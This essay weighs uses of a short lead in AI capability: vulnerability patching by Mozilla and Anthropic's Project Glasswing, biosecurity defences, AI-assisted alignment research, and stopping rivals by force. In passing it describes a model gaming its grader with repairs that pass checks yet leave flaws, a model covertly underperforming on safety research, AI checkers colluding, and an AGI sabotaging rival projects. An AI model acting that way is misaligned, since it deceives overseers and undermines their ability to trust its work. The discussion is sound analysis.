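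If Firefox is running out of flaws, the number of security patches should eventually fall. It was still high in late October, when Firefox 159 shipped with 167 of them, as *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports. This doesn't prove Mozilla wrong, because the models used to find flaws keep improving. Mozilla has also begun publishing a separate notice for each flaw it finds in-house, and *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) warns that such counts are an unreliable measure of security.

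Changing a program's design can protect it for longer than repairing a single flaw. Mozilla once changed Firefox's design to block a whole family of attacks, and its records show that Mythos Preview tried such attacks many times and failed. Mozilla is now trying to reduce the risk that a published repair reveals the flaw to attackers. Taking over Firefox usually requires at least two flaws, one to run code inside a web page's isolated process and another to break out of it. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla plans to publish repairs for the two layers at different times, so that an attacker who studies the latest repairs learns only half of what an attack needs. Mozilla has not said when this will begin.

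### How many flaws people have repaired

Few organisations are as well placed as Mozilla, which has paid staff and can update hundreds of millions of browsers over the internet. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public but would give it to selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through Project Glasswing. The programme began with about 50 partners. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

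The partners' repairs are mostly out of public view, but Anthropic publishes figures for the flaws that Claude models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November ones from the same page as Anthropic (2026) later updated it:

| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known repairs | Share repaired |
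|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Between those dates, the people who maintain the software repaired about three flaws a day, while the number of reports grew by about 21 a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to deal with the reports they already had. Anthropic's models had also flagged almost 38,000 suspected flaws by November, of which outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376.

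In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic had probably not counted some repairs because nobody had announced them. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, also had too much to do, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

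The first reason no longer applies to the May reports. Even if all 629 repairs concerned flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have repaired fewer than 40 per cent of those flaws in more than five months. The true share could be higher if many of the reports were duplicates, which Anthropic has since removed from its totals, or if Anthropic missed many repairs. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that nobody has repaired.

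Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and found something "fishy" about data that Anthropic would not release in detail. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience doesn't settle that point, because Mozilla was improving its own system while changing models. In tests, though, Mythos Preview was ahead of other models at building attacks, which makes early access valuable to defenders who want to know which flaws are dangerous.

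Later in the summer Patrick Garrity (2026), writing for the security firm VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The headline count was 421 repairs, but the detailed list showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. So the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, though it still contains many serious flaws.

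Better AI alone would not have cleared this backlog. Businesses using another Anthropic tool, with a less capable model that anyone could buy, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. A lead of a few months improves security more if somebody pays for maintainers before it begins. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, April 2026) predicted a temporary advantage for well-resourced defenders rather than lasting control, and the figures so far fit that prediction well.

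This use of a lead depends relatively little on alignment research. If a model reports a flaw and supplies a test that crashes the program, the maintainer can run the test without trusting the model. Accepting the model's repair requires more trust. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend checking that the flaw is gone and that the program still works, but a model that has learned to satisfy its grader might write a repair that passes both checks and leaves a related flaw open. Research on reward hacking therefore helps defenders directly.

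### Why pathogens are a harder case

A software company can write a fix in a day and send it to every customer that night, but protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December. Even that unusually fast development took longer than open-weight models usually take to catch up with closed ones, and factories then had to make billions of doses.

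Defenders also can't search for biological weaknesses as Mozilla searches its code. Firefox has a finite number of lines, and once its developers repair a flaw, it is gone from every updated copy. Nobody has a list of every pathogen that someone might design, so defences have to work against germs that nobody has seen yet. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks early, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in biosecurity and offers these as a sketch.

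Some of these measures take longer than others. A government can buy masks in months if factories have them to sell, but developing a universal flu vaccine may take many years. Preparation has to begin well before a model reaches the dangerous level, and Toner thought models were already close enough to helping novices make known pathogens that governments should start at once. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues more generally for such work as a complement to changing what AI systems can do.

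Attackers are also slower in biology. They need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, whereas a hacker can try an attack as soon as the model has written it. These needs give governments places to intervene, such as the companies that sell DNA. But if someone releases a dangerous virus, defenders can't recall it. Not publishing a model with strong biological abilities is therefore worth more than not publishing one with strong hacking abilities, because biological defences take years to build and each month of delay gives defenders more time.

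Alignment contributes little to stockpiles and laboratories, although trustworthy AI might speed up vaccine design. Toner says her approach is not meant to address loss of control. People have long experience adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none adapting to machines more capable than they are.

### Using AI to speed up safety research

A developer with a lead could use its best models for alignment research. If the models made safety researchers three times as productive, a five-month lead would allow as much safety research as 15 months of ordinary work. The results would still be available after competitors caught up.

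Karnofsky suggests that careful developers start with limited systems that lack ambitious aims, and have some systems check the work of others in ways that make it hard for them to collude against people. This method can begin before alignment is completely solved, as long as the models are trustworthy enough to help find the next part of the solution and there are people who can tell good research from bad.

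Even that is in doubt, because a developer that relied on a model like GPT-6 Astra, which covertly underperformed on some safety research, could waste much of its lead. The same models also speed up capabilities research, so they may make alignment harder even as they help solve it. If capabilities research also becomes three times as fast, the 15 months of safety work must cover 15 months of new capabilities.

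A developer can also do all of this before releasing the model. According to an analysis in Lawfare, some of the most serious future risks may come from AI that companies use internally, and rules about releases don't cover those risks. This use of a lead depends on alignment more than the other peaceful uses do, and it is among the hardest for outsiders to check.

### Giving later developers a cheap method

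Dynomight's last hope was that safe systems might be as effective as unsafe ones. Leading developers can try to make them so and publish the method. Followers would then use it for the same reason that every chatbot company trains its models to follow instructions.

Karnofsky points out how demanding this is. He would find the situation nerve-racking even if a safe system took only 10 per cent more effort than a dangerous one, because so many developers might decline to make that effort. If 20 developers follow the leaders and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of adopting the method, the chance that all of them do is only 12 per cent. If the method takes so little extra effort that each has a 99 per cent chance, the figure rises to 82 per cent. Small reductions in effort can therefore matter a lot once a method already requires little. A world with good defences could also tolerate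 a few failures.

Karnofsky wants developers to share safety methods widely and keep dangerous knowledge to themselves, but admits that some information is useful both for building a system and for making it safe. A company might also keep a good safety method secret because the method improves its product.

Misuse would still be a danger even if every developer adopted the method, since Herd's scenario begins with the method already widespread and every AGI obeying its owner.

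### Gaining time for laws and agreements

A developer that is clearly ahead can slow down without losing first place, and Anthropic has promised to do so in some circumstances. The extra time is useful only if others act during it. Karnofsky imagines companies agreeing on tests for dangerous systems and committing not to deploy any that fail. In his scenario, new companies then feel pressure to do the same, and governments eventually turn the practice into laws and treaties that they enforce by monitoring.

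That sequence takes much longer than a few months. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from first proposal to law in force. A short lead could give lawmakers time to finish something they had nearly agreed on, but hardly enough to begin and complete a treaty, especially without tested ways of verifying compliance.

Alignment research can supply evidence that persuades people to act. For example, researchers might train a small model to hide bad goals and show that standard tests miss them. Karnofsky thinks such demonstrations could make many developers more careful. He also thinks evidence that the danger is low would be useful, because it would let careful developers move faster.

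This assumes that the competitors want to slow down. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the common view of AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If some developers are racing because they want to, extra time and better evidence will change their behaviour less than a law would.

### Stopping others by force

The remaining option is to use the lead to prevent anyone else from building a comparable system. Herd thinks an AGI would have to do this by conventional methods if progress is fairly slow, such as breaking into rival projects to sabotage them and then monitoring everyone to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war.

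Rivals could also sabotage the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, using methods from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think the leading powers are already in this position. If they are right, a country that openly used its head start to stop everyone else would give its rivals a strong reason to attack before it succeeded.

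This use of a lead requires more from alignment than any other. Maintainers can reject a bad repair, and researchers can repeat a faulty experiment, but it may be impossible to correct a mistake by an AI that controls weapons and watches the whole world. The people giving it orders would also need to be trustworthy, as would their successors, because the monitoring could never stop. Herd's hope for a moratorium with minimal force depends on other governments accepting it. Without their consent, the first group with AGI would be asking everyone else to submit permanently to its judgement because of a lead that may have been only a few months long.
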